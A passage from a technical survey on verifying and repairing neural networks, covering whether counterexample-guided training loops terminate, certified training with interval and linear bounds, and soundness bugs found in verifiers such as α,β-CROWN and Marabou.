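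This is consistent with the theorem because neither method ran the idealised loop. Ouroboros adds counterexamples to the data and fits a least-squares line, which can still break the rule at a stored key. SpecRepair penalises violations at stored keys, but it trained by gradient descent and was limited to two rounds, compared with five for Ouroboros. Boetius and colleagues also wrote their own version of Ouroboros because the original code was not public. With unlimited rounds and exact fitting, the loop would have repaired the same 72 models.

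Some models are linear in their weights but nonlinear in their inputs. Their worst input may lie away from the corners of the input region, but training is still a convex problem if the loss is convex. *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge* (2020) fits such a model to scarce production data. In each round, a global optimiser searches for the worst violation of each required monotonic trend, and a quadratic program then fits the model under all the stored constraints. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021) proves that, for convex problems, two versions of the loop end after finitely many rounds with a result that satisfies all of the infinitely many constraints. The result is as close to the optimum as the developer wants, and each round only has to solve its own problem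 approximately. Neural networks lack this convexity, since averaging the weights of two networks that satisfy a specification can produce a network that violates it.

### Counterexamples that creep towards a limit

All these results depend on how the verifier chooses its counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues show that an early-exit verifier, which may return any violation, can keep the loop running forever even for a model with a single weight. The model is f(x) = θ − x, its output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and the training loss is |θ|, so training keeps θ as small as the stored points allow. The right answer is θ = 1. Suppose the verifier's N-th counterexample is

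x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

Training then sets θ to exactly this value, and the next point in the sequence is again a valid counterexample.

| Round | Counterexample | θ after training | Largest remaining violation, at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.510 |

The weight approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation would return x = 1 at the start, and one correction would be enough.

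A real verifier is unlikely to produce this sequence, but even one that picks violations at random would not finish. Every counterexample lies between θ and 1, so a random one halves the remaining gap on average. After 20 rounds the expected gap is about one millionth, which may be harmless but is not zero. The loop fails to finish partly because each correction moves θ only as far as the limit.

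### Inputs without limits

Looking for the worst violation does not help if the input range is infinite. In another example from Boetius and colleagues, a network with one weight θ has two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). Their sum must be at least 1 for every real x, and the loss is the first output.

The weight θ = −1 solves the problem, because the first output is then 1 at every input. However, this solution has a loss of 1, while every positive θ has a loss of zero. Suppose training starts at θ = 0. Both outputs are then zero for every x ≥ 0, so these inputs are all equally bad and the verifier may return x = 0. Training can satisfy the rule there with zero loss by choosing θ = 1. The verifier then returns x = 1, training chooses θ = 2, and so on. A large enough positive θ satisfies the rule at any finite set of stored points, but no positive θ satisfies it for all real numbers,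 so the weight keeps moving away from the solution.

If x has to lie between 0 and 10, the same loop stops after at most 11 counterexamples, because θ = 11 satisfies the rule on the whole range. The example is therefore weak evidence about ordinary specifications, in which distances, speeds and pixel values have limits. It also uses an unusual network. For a standard fully connected network, Boetius and colleagues show the same failure only when training changes a single bias and keeps the other weights fixed. They add that gradient training would get stuck even earlier, because the satisfaction function is flat around the worst counterexamples and gives no direction for improvement.

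### The open case

Most practical systems use a network with hidden layers and a bounded input range. The corner proof doesn't apply to them because the worst input can be anywhere in that range, and the runaway-weight counterexample doesn't apply because the inputs can't keep growing with the weight. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the idealised loop ends in this case nor find an example in which it doesn't.

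The question still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to control policies and repeats that the resulting policy is safe if the loop uses a verifier and ends, but that the loop is not guaranteed to end. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which trains certificates that a system's runs converge towards one another, also lists limitations on convergence. Under somewhat stronger conditions on training, however, one can show that the loop ends for neural networks too.

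### How a margin limits the number of rounds

Suppose that training the earlier model, θ − x, must leave an output of at least 0.1 at every stored point. Any counterexample x the verifier returns is larger than the current θ, and the next θ is at least x + 0.1. Each round therefore raises θ by more than 0.1, and the rule holds on the whole range after at most ten counterexamples. However, θ may end as high as 1.1 instead of 1.

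Mutapcic and Boyd's convergence proof uses a similar idea. They show that solutions from different rounds must lie a minimum distance apart, so only finitely many fit in a bounded set. The following argument adapts this to the inputs instead of the weights, and is not a theorem from their paper.

Write g(x) for s(f(x)), the satisfaction function at input x with the current weights, and measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose that two conditions hold in every round, with the same numbers m > 0 and L:

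- g(xᵢ) ≥ m at every stored counterexample xᵢ;
- g changes by at most L per unit of distance.

A new counterexample x has g(x) < 0, so g differs by more than m between x and any stored xᵢ. A change that large requires a distance of more than m/L, so counterexamples from different rounds are all more than m/L apart.

Now rescale the n inputs so that each runs from 0 to 1, and divide this unit box into small cubes by cutting each side into ⌈L/m⌉ equal parts, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two points in the same cube are at most m/L apart, so no cube can contain counterexamples from two different rounds. The number of rounds that produce a counterexample is therefore at most

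⌈L/m⌉ⁿ.

For L/m = 10 and one input, this gives 10, as for θ − x above. For L/m = 20 and five inputs, it gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million. If a specification has several properties, each has its own limit, and the limits add up. The counterexamples don't have to be the worst violations, so an early-exit verifier is good enough. But the verifier must reach a verdict in every round, and the store must never discard a point.

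Mutapcic and Boyd's own version counts weights. Let p be the number of weights, R the radius of a ball that contains every set of weights the loop may choose, G the most that the satisfaction function can change per unit of change in the weights, and V the largest violation the developer will accept. The number of rounds is then at most

(2RG/V + 1)ᵖ.

The published formula lacks the factor of 2 because the proof uses the diameter of a ball as its radius, but the loop still ends. The proof requires a verifier that finds the worst violation, but not convexity, which only makes each round of training easier. A developer who wants no violations at all can train for s ≥ V and stop once the verifier proves s ≥ 0.

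The exponent makes this limit enormous for neural networks, since an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) derives similar limits that grow like ε^(−d) for a tolerance ε and d decision variables. A more general method stores linear formulas that move the points as the variables change, which reduces the growth to ε^(−d/2). With ε = 0.01 and d = 5, the limit falls from 10 billion to 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

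These limits prove that the loop ends, but they are no use for estimating how long it takes, because actual runs are far shorter. Mutapcic and Boyd chose settings for 40 antennas whose exact positions were uncertain, a problem with about 80 variables. Their loop reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20 rounds, and the design was already very good after 10.

### What training does not ensure

Ordinary training guarantees neither of the two conditions. A standard loss doesn't prevent L, which describes how steep the network can be, from growing from round to round. If L doubles whenever the loop adds a counterexample, new counterexamples can lie ever closer to the old ones. A fixed limit on the size of the weights would prevent this, because a ReLU network with bounded weights has bounded steepness, but the limit may also leave the network unable to satisfy the stored constraints.

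A larger margin does not help if the network meets it only by scaling up its output. Multiplying every output by 10 can raise the margin tenfold, but it also raises L tenfold, so L/m stays the same. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* deals with scaling by normalising the quantity it trains on. It also ties the training margin to the slack the verifier needs for its proof. If the margin were smaller than that slack, the loss could be zero at every stored point while the verifier still rejected the network, and gradient steps would no longer change the weights.

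The other condition, a margin at every stored point, can fail because training does not find suitable weights, and for some rules no such weights exist. Monotonicity requires f(x′) − f(x) ≥ 0 for ordered pairs. These include pairs with x = x′, where the difference is always zero, so no network can satisfy the rule with a positive margin. The robot's rule that compares mopping near a person with mopping near an animal has the same problem, because a scene containing both can take both places in the comparison. Lyapunov conditions also lose their margin at the target, where V stops falling, so developers leave out a small region around it.

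A developer who knows L in advance does not need counterexamples. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a barrier function after a new unsafe area appears. It covers the affected region with a grid so that every state is within a distance η of a grid point, and requires a margin at the grid points large enough to cover the states in between. With L = 10 and η = 0.01, a margin of 0.1 is enough. The repair changes only the last layer and limits its total weight, so a single linear program replaces the loop. However, the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the program must include all of them from the start, whereas a loop stores only the points where violations occurred.

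### The argument from learning theory

Zavatteri and colleagues give a different reason to expect their loop to end. Their properties consist of linear conditions, so they can restrict the search to piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. They conclude that a large enough network can satisfy the property. They then cite a theorem from learning theory that a finite number of samples is enough to learn such a function to a given accuracy with high probability, and infer that the loop ends with high probability.

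This inference has several gaps. The theorem assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution, but the solver picks each counterexample because the current network fails on it. The theorem also bounds only the average error, while the loop continues as long as the solver can find a single violation, however rare.

In the robot experiment, a small average error would not even be evidence that the network follows the rule about mopping near children, because a network that reproduced all the original ratings perfectly would break that rule. Knowing that some large enough network exists also gives little reason to expect that 54 hidden nodes are enough, or that training will find the right weights.

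All 30 runs may have ended for a simpler reason. Zavatteri and colleagues start every round from new random weights. If each new network has at least a probability q of satisfying the property, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the chance that the loop is still running after k rounds is at most (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 5%, this is about 0.6% after 100 rounds. Nobody has shown that such a q exists for these networks, but it is plausible, since a network that gives nearly constant scores can satisfy either property. This argument holds even if the network learns nothing from the counterexamples, so a loop that ends is not by itself evidence that they helped. Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may run forever and leave a full analysis to later work.

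### Early-exit verifiers in practice

To find out whether early-exit verifiers cause trouble in practice, Boetius and colleagues changed the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or search for the worst one. In both modes it returned one counterexample per round, and SpecRepair's training method removed it. They repaired four kinds of network:

- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2;
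- a network for handwritten digits, repaired 50 times for different groups of 25 pictures, so that small changes to these pictures would not alter the answer;
- a network with 20 hidden nodes that predicts whether two particles collide, repaired in a similar way for 100 groups of ten inputs;
- the first-stage networks of 50 learned indexes.

In the next table, "worst" means searching for the most-violating counterexample and "first" means early exit. Boetius and colleagues presented these percentages with the paper. They counted running times within 30 seconds of each other as equal, so the pairs do not add up to 100%.

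| Networks | Faster with worst | Faster with first | Fewer rounds with worst | Fewer rounds with first | Repaired with worst | Repaired with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0% | 97% | 79% | 18% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Digits | 6% | 86% | 56% | 20% | 96% | 100% |
| Particles | 9% | 10% | 56% | 28% | 90% | 90% |
| Index, first stage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 92% |

Training on the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds. On the aircraft networks, this advantage was probably even clearer than the table suggests. The 18% in favour of early exit is six networks, about as many as exceeded the three-hour limit during the search for the worst violation. But each search for the worst violation took so long that early exit was almost always faster overall. Median accuracy after repair differed by less than half a percentage point between the two modes.

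None of the failed repairs resembled the endless sequence for θ − x. They failed because time ran out or because training could not remove the stored counterexamples, and the number of rounds never became unusually high. Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why early exit works so well. Part of the reason may be that training had to satisfy the stored constraints with a margin of 0.0001, which rules out endless sequences as long as the networks' steepness stays bounded. The margin cannot explain why the runs were so short, because even with L = 1 and five inputs it would allow up to 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, rounds.

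### Starting with a falsifier

A falsifier can save more time if it suits the network. Boetius and colleagues tested two falsifiers, calling the early-exit verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples. One falsifier, projected gradient descent from ten random starting points, was about ten times as fast as the verifier on the digit network and sometimes found larger violations. Repair with it was the fastest of four options in 70% of cases, but in 26% the early-exit verifier alone was faster. The verifier often found more counterexamples after the falsifier ran out, so the loop needed several further rounds.

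On the aircraft networks, gradient descent generally found no counterexamples, although every network violated the property. SpecRepair's global optimiser did find them, again about ten times as fast as the verifier. Total time fell by a smaller factor, because the optimiser sometimes led to more rounds or to a final network that took longer to verify. The optimiser brought no advantage on the digit network, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs and a picture has 784. On the two smallest kinds of network, the verifier was already so fast that neither falsifier helped.

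The choice of counterexample search can occasionally affect the repaired network as well as the repair time. When the global optimiser supplied the counterexamples, the repaired aircraft network N₂,₇ gave the same advice as the original on only 14.5% of inputs, the same figure as in the first SpecRepair study. When the early-exit verifier alone supplied them, the repaired network agreed with the original on 99.5% of inputs. Both repaired networks provably satisfied property 2, and their average score errors were almost equal (0.16 and 0.17).

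## Training on whole regions instead of single counterexamples

Training on a stored counterexample corrects a network at one input, and a verifier then has to check all the others. Certified training instead computes a bound on the worst output over a whole region of inputs at every training step, and changes the weights to improve that bound. Once the bound satisfies the specification, the network's output does too for every input in the region.

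### Interval bounds on a small network

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, explain the idea with a network that advises a self-driving car whether to report or ignore a nearby object. Its inputs are the speed v at which the object approaches and its angle θ in radians. It has two hidden neurons and two output scores, and the higher score wins:

q₁ = max(0, v + 0.5θ)

q₂ = max(0, v − θ)

report = q₁ − q₂

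ignore = 0.5q₁ + q₂

The car must not ignore a stationary or approaching object in front of it. "Report" must therefore score higher than "ignore" for every v from 0 to 5 and θ from 0.5 to 2.5. At v = 4 and θ = 1, "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25, so this input is a counterexample.

Interval bounds come from the same calculation, carried out with ranges instead of single numbers:

- v + 0.5θ lies between 0.25 and 6.25, and so does q₁.
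- v − θ lies between −2.5 and 4.5, so q₂ lies between 0 and 4.5.
- "Report" lies between 0.25 − 4.5 = −4.25 and 6.25 − 0 = 6.25.
- "Ignore" lies between 0.125 + 0 = 0.125 and 3.125 + 4.5 = 7.625.

"Ignore" can therefore exceed "report" by at most 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. The bound is loose because it combines the two score ranges as if they were independent, although both scores depend on the same q₁. The lowest "report" score needs q₁ = 0.25 and the highest "ignore" score needs q₁ = 6.25, so no input gives both.

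Halving the range of each input produces four smaller regions with tighter bounds.

| Region | Bound on the violation | True worst violation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 11.875 | 6.375 |
| v 0–2.5, θ 0.5–1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 |
| v 0–2.5, θ 1.5–2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 |
| v 2.5–5, θ 0.5–1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 |
| v 2.5–5, θ 1.5–2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 |

The gap between bound and truth falls from 5.5 to 2.75, and another round of halving reduces it to 1.375 in the worst region.

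Splitting cannot repair this network, because the violation is real, but it can help prove a repaired one correct. Suppose training changes the output layer to report = q₁ + q₂ and ignore = 0.5q₁. The rule now holds everywhere by at least 0.125. Over the whole range, however, interval bounds show only that "report" is at least 0.25 and "ignore" is at most 3.125. After one split into quarters, the two quarters with v above 2.5 pass. Splitting the other two proves the rule for v above 1.25, and after five rounds every region passes. Most of the range needs only coarse regions, so cutting all of it equally finely would be wasteful.

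Bounding the difference between the scores directly can also replace splitting. Here that difference is 0.5q₁ + q₂, which is at least 0.125 on the whole range. The linear bounds in verifiers such as α,β-CROWN preserve some of the relationships between neurons that this calculation relies on.

### ART: splitting the regions with the largest loss

In ART, the loss on a region is the bound on the violation, or zero if the bound already satisfies the rule. In the example, Lin and colleagues also divide by √2 to turn the difference in scores into a distance. The bound consists of additions, multiplications and maxima, so ordinary gradient training can lower it. In each iteration, ART adds the losses of all regions to the usual loss on the training data and updates the weights. It then halves the regions with the largest losses, each along the input that seems to affect its loss most.

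ART stops when the region losses are all zero and the ordinary loss is low enough. Because the regions cover the entire input set, zero loss on all of them proves that the network meets the specification. The one exception is a strict inequality, which needs a small margin, as with the label-free loss in Ouroboros. In the car example, the loss reached zero after 11 iterations, with 76 regions.

For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Lin and colleagues used linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. Of the 45 networks, 36 violated at least one of their safety properties. Accuracy again means agreement with the original network's advice, here on 5,000 random inputs.

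| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% |
| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% |
| 9 safe | No | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% |

With splitting, training ended with a proof for every network, after 69 seconds on average. This includes property 8 on N₂,₉, where all four methods in the SpecRepair comparison failed. Even the nine safe networks, which needed no repair, lost some accuracy, with their advice changing on almost 4% of inputs. Some of that change comes from making the networks provable, but some may come from retraining on only 10,000 random inputs. SpecRepair's median accuracy was 99.5%, for a much easier specification.

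Splitting made less difference here than the example suggests, since training without it failed on only about three networks. It mattered more for a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. That network had 500 properties to satisfy, each covering a small region around one data point. Splitting raised the number of properties ART proved from 420 to 481, and accuracy from 86.3% to 96.8%. The loss never reached zero, so the other 19 properties may be false or just unproven.

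Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the aircraft networks on counterexamples from a verifier. This failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and they stopped after 20 epochs without further improvement. They conclude that counterexample-guided training is hard to use for safety. SpecRepair's later success on property 2, with growing penalty weights, suggests that the way Lin and colleagues trained on counterexamples was part of the problem.

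### A list of regions instead of a queue

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a similar method for controllers with a stability certificate. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, developed it. The training set is a list of boxes that together cover the whole range of states. The loss for one box is

max(0, B + ε) + λ · max(0, A + ε),

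where B is the bound on the violation in the box, A is the worst violation that projected gradient descent finds there, ε is a small margin and λ is a weight. The second term is the familiar counterexample loss. It removes most real violations quickly, which leaves the first term to make the network provable.

After each epoch, the program halves every box whose bound still allows a violation. It tries a cut along each input and keeps the one that gives the lowest total loss. A separate loss term rewards a large region of attraction. Without it, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making the certificate so high everywhere that almost no state counts as part of the region.

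The list differs from a counterexample queue in several ways.

| | Counterexample queue | List of regions |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is | an input at which an earlier network broke the rule | a box of inputs, with or without a violation |
| The entries cover | places where a search found violations | the entire input set |
| The program removes | old entries, if the queue has a size limit | a box, when it adds the two halves |
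| Zero loss means | the network obeys the rule at the stored inputs | the network obeys the rule at every input |

Replacing a box with its two halves cannot cause forgetting, as removing a point from a queue can, because the halves cover the same inputs. Boxes that pass also stay on the list, since later training may break the rule inside them. A positive loss is weaker evidence of a counterexample for a box than for a point, because the bound on the box may just be too loose, as with the spurious counterexamples in Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm experiment.

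Shi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier counterexample-guided one. The table gives the final verification time and the volume of the proven region of attraction. "Reused" means that the verifier started from the boxes left over from training. In the last row, the controller must estimate the drone's state from measurements.

| System (inputs) | Time, counterexamples | Time, regions | Time, regions reused | Volume, counterexamples | Volume, regions |
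|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Path tracking, strong motor (2) | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Planar drone (6) | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 |
| Planar drone, estimated state (8) | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The networks were easier to verify in the first three systems, even though the regions to check were larger. In the last system, the saving depended on reusing the boxes. The tutorial reports a smaller gain for the planar drone, whose model is "5 times faster to verify". Training on regions often took longer than training on counterexamples, so some of the time saved in verification is spent on training instead.

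Training alone did not produce a proof in any of these runs. Between 94.0% and 99.9993% of the boxes passed at the end of training, and α,β-CROWN had to split the rest further. For the drone with an estimated state, it examined 2.7 billion boxes. For the planar drone with a known state, the list of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. Storing their limits as 32-bit numbers takes about 1.4 GB, compared with 17 MB for the largest store in the robot experiment. Every epoch also has to compute a bound for each box.

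In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues divide the states of a system into boxes and give the network the box instead of the exact state, so it chooses one action for the entire box. For instance, a car at position −0.9 with velocity −0.4 belongs to the box with positions from −1.0 to −0.8 and velocities from −0.5 to −0.3. The controlled system then has finitely many states, so a separate program called a model checker can test rules about whole runs. Trainify splits each box that the model checker returns as a counterexample into smaller boxes, to let the network choose different actions within it, and continues training.

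### Barrier certificates without a separate verifier

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a barrier function until the region loss is exactly zero and need no verifier afterwards. The function must be positive in unsafe states, zero or negative in starting states, and decreasing wherever it equals zero. Each condition has its own loss term, which includes a small margin if the inequality is strict.

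The third condition is the hardest to train because the set where the function is zero moves whenever the weights change. In every epoch, the program splits the state space again, discards the parts where the function cannot be zero, and bounds the function's rate of change on the rest. It uses zonotopes, which are shapes like slanted boxes that preserve more of the dependencies between neurons' values than intervals do.

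The table compares set-based training with FOSSIL, a program that alternates between training and verification. The figures are averages over ten runs, and set-based training succeeded in every run.

| System (variables) | Set-based time | FOSSIL time | FOSSIL success | FOSSIL cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets (2) | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.1 |
| Two Barriers (2) | 0.6 s | 2.8 s | 100% | 3.6 |
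| Peruffo (4) | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% | 4.9 |
| Peruffo (6) | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 70% | 11.2 |
| Peruffo (8) | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% | 17.4 |
| Darboux (2) | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 90% | 8.3 |
| Polynomial (2) | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lyapunov (3) | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 100% | 1.3 |
| Exponential (2) | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.1 |
| Ratschan, four systems (3–9) | 0.5–1.1 s | 0.9–1.6 s | 100% | 1.0 |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. The advantage of set-based training is clearest on the Peruffo systems, where FOSSIL needed many cycles. On the Ratschan systems, FOSSIL's first candidate always passed, so it never retrained on a counterexample, and those results are little help in comparing the two approaches. The programs also ran on different computers.

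Two other programs that they tested, SynNBC and PRoTECT, cannot handle the Exponential and Ratschan systems, whose equations are not polynomials.

The perfect success rate depended on choosing suitable settings for each system. A second experiment tested three network shapes with four ways of splitting the state space. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four splits.

| System | One linear layer | One hidden layer of 8 | Two hidden layers of 5 |
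|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo, 4 variables | 100% | 40–90% | 30–50% |
| Lyapunov | 20–60% | 0–100% | 0–80% |
| Exponential | 0% | 0–60% | 0–90% |

A single linear layer never produced a certificate for the Exponential system within 10,000 epochs, and larger networks also failed on it when the regions were split coarsely. On the simplest system, larger networks did worse, probably because bounds become looser with every layer. A failed run returns no counterexample, so the developer cannot tell whether the function is wrong or the regions are too large. The networks were also tiny, and in the main comparison eight of the 13 systems used a single linear layer, which can only separate safe from unsafe states with a flat surface.

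### What bounds cost in accuracy

Most research on certified training concerns image recognition, where each region is a small neighbourhood of one training picture. Researchers measure clean accuracy on unchanged pictures, attack accuracy when an attack tries to alter the pictures to cause errors, and certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a verifier proves will be classified correctly under every permitted alteration. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, attack accuracy is never below certified accuracy. The difference is the share of pictures for which the attack failed to cause an error but the verifier could not prove that no permitted alteration would.

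An attack underestimates the worst loss in a region and a bound overestimates it, so the leading methods combine them. One of these, MTL-IBP, trains on

α · (loss from the bound) + (1 − α) · (loss from the attack).

In the car example, the counterexample at v = 4 and θ = 1 has a violation of 3.75. The true maximum over the region is 6.375, and the computed upper bound is 11.875. Weighting the bound by α = 0.3 and the counterexample's violation by 0.7 gives 6.19. SABR instead computes bounds only on a smaller box around the input that the attack found, so a low SABR loss does not prove that the specification holds in the rest of the region.

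Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared such methods over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, with 300 tuning trials for each method and task. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, SABR gave the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. For changes of up to 8/255, the original interval method was still competitive, and they found only marginal progress since it was introduced. At this size, they searched for networks that labelled at least 40% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of at least 25%.

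They also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the test pictures. Tuning on separate pictures gave worse trade-offs for every method.

These networks still need a verifier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, checking the selected networks for the smaller changes took 1,311 hours in total for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged.

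Certified training sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies it to variational autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. On handwritten digits, certified training lowered the guaranteed reconstruction error from 0.0143 to 0.0089 but made ordinary performance slightly worse.

Training on bounds therefore makes most sense when a rule must hold over a whole range, the predictor has few inputs, and final verification would otherwise take hours. Even then, it does not always give better results. In the learned-index test, training with a penalty on bounds ran out of time where training on counterexamples succeeded, although the penalty had an odd formula. The two-stage controller method based on Zubov's function also reached larger regions of attraction than Shi and colleagues' method, which trains on bounds.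 This may be partly because the two-stage method's training box could grow, while Shi and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

Covering the whole input range with a list of boxes becomes impractical for networks with many inputs, because the number of boxes grows too quickly. Image methods avoid this by covering only the neighbourhoods of known images. If a rule applies to the whole input range of such a network, a developer can still store the points where violations occur, but then needs a verifier that can handle the finished network.

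## What a verified result guarantees

If the loop ends with a proof and the verifier is right, the guarantee is only that this network f satisfies this property (X, Y), meaning that f(x) lies in Y for every input x in X. For the taxi network, this means that every trip of up to 50 km gets a fare between 3 and 200 euros. The fares may still not be sensible, because a network that output 100 euros for every trip would also pass. The proof also doesn't cover trips longer than 50 km, so the network could output a fare of minus 40 euros for a trip of 51 km.

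### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers have bugs. If a verifier wrongly reports a violation, running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes the mistake. If it wrongly reports that a property is proved, the mistake is usually discovered only if another program finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench covers cases where other programs rarely find one. Its 26 small networks, which Zhou and colleagues trained with the sliding window described earlier, have 206 planted counterexamples, one for each of 206 properties. Gradient attacks with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each found none of them.

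Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting a problem into cases. The table lists the five networks for which at least one verifier reported a false proof, and shows both results where the two ways of splitting gave different ones.

| Network | Planted counterexamples | False proofs, α,β-CROWN | False proofs, NeuralSAT | False proofs, Marabou 2023 |
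|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 or 6 | 9 or 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

All the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use, so their agreement was not independent evidence. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and replaces the numbers inside it with their average. The library's code assumed that the window always moves by its own width. If a window of three moves one place at a time along five numbers, the layer has three outputs, but a program that assumes steps of three would calculate only one, and its bounds would describe a different network. The library's developers have fixed the bug, and both verifiers have adopted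 the fix.

Marabou's developers suspect a fault in the way their program works with Gurobi, an optimisation solver, but the exact cause is still unknown. The 2024 version reported no false results, though it doesn't support the vision transformers that account for 19 of the 29 errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had also reported every property as proved in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image-recognition networks. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and the team that proposed the benchmark had filtered out pictures on which an attack succeeded. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

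PyRAT never wrongly returned "proved" on SoundnessBench, but it also returned "proved" less often, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. On the simplest convolutional networks, it proved 25% of the properties that had no planted counterexample, compared with up to 45% for α,β-CROWN.

Testers can also construct problems whose answers they know in advance. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 competition that translates 100 random logical formulas into networks. Some choice of true and false values makes 50 of the formulas true, so their networks have counterexamples. No such choice exists for the other 50, so the property holds for their networks. The benchmark can therefore expose both false proofs and missed violations.

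### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof-producing verifier outputs its verdict with a record of its reasoning. A smaller program can check this record, which removes much of the need to trust the verifier's code. For a ReLU network, the record can list the cases into which the verifier split the problem, with the numbers needed to check that each case contains no counterexample.

In the two-node network used to explain the robot experiment, one case had N(x) = −2x − 6 for x between −7/3 and 0. A counterexample there would have to satisfy

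x + 7/3 ≥ 0 and −2x − 6 > 0.

Multiplying the first condition by 2 and adding the second gives −4/3 > 0, which is false. The record for this case therefore needs only the multipliers 2 and 1. The checker can do this arithmetic exactly, with fractions. The verifier can use fast, approximate arithmetic to find the multipliers, because the check fails if they are wrong.

The checker must also confirm that the cases cover all of X, and it must derive the conditions from the network itself. If it copied the conditions from a verifier that had parsed a pooling layer incorrectly, it would accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

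A property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a real computer, which rounds its results. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 16,777,217, so the computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216. A node that adds these two numbers and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0, although it would get 1 if it subtracted first. If a rule requires the result to be at least 0.5, the node satisfies it in exact arithmetic but breaks it on the computer when it adds first. These numbers are extreme, but smaller rounding errors matter whenever a property holds by a tiny margin. A verifier can allow for them by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

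Rounding also affects counterexamples. Suppose a rule covers inputs up to 1 and the network first breaks it at 1.00005. If the judges allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, one verifier can correctly prove the rule while another correctly reports a violation. Ladner and colleagues therefore removed this tolerance in 2026. A counterexample must now lie strictly within the input limits, and one that breaks the output rule only because of a tolerance no longer refutes another verifier's proof.

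The competition does not yet require checkable proofs, though the organisers call this a longer-term goal. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers and can't check results from most others. Independent checks may become more important as language models write more of the code for verifiers. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it came second in 2026. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track.

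### No violation found and no violation possible

Another 2026 entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports a property as true if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On the ACAS Xu networks, SobolBox reported 115 properties as true and received no penalties.

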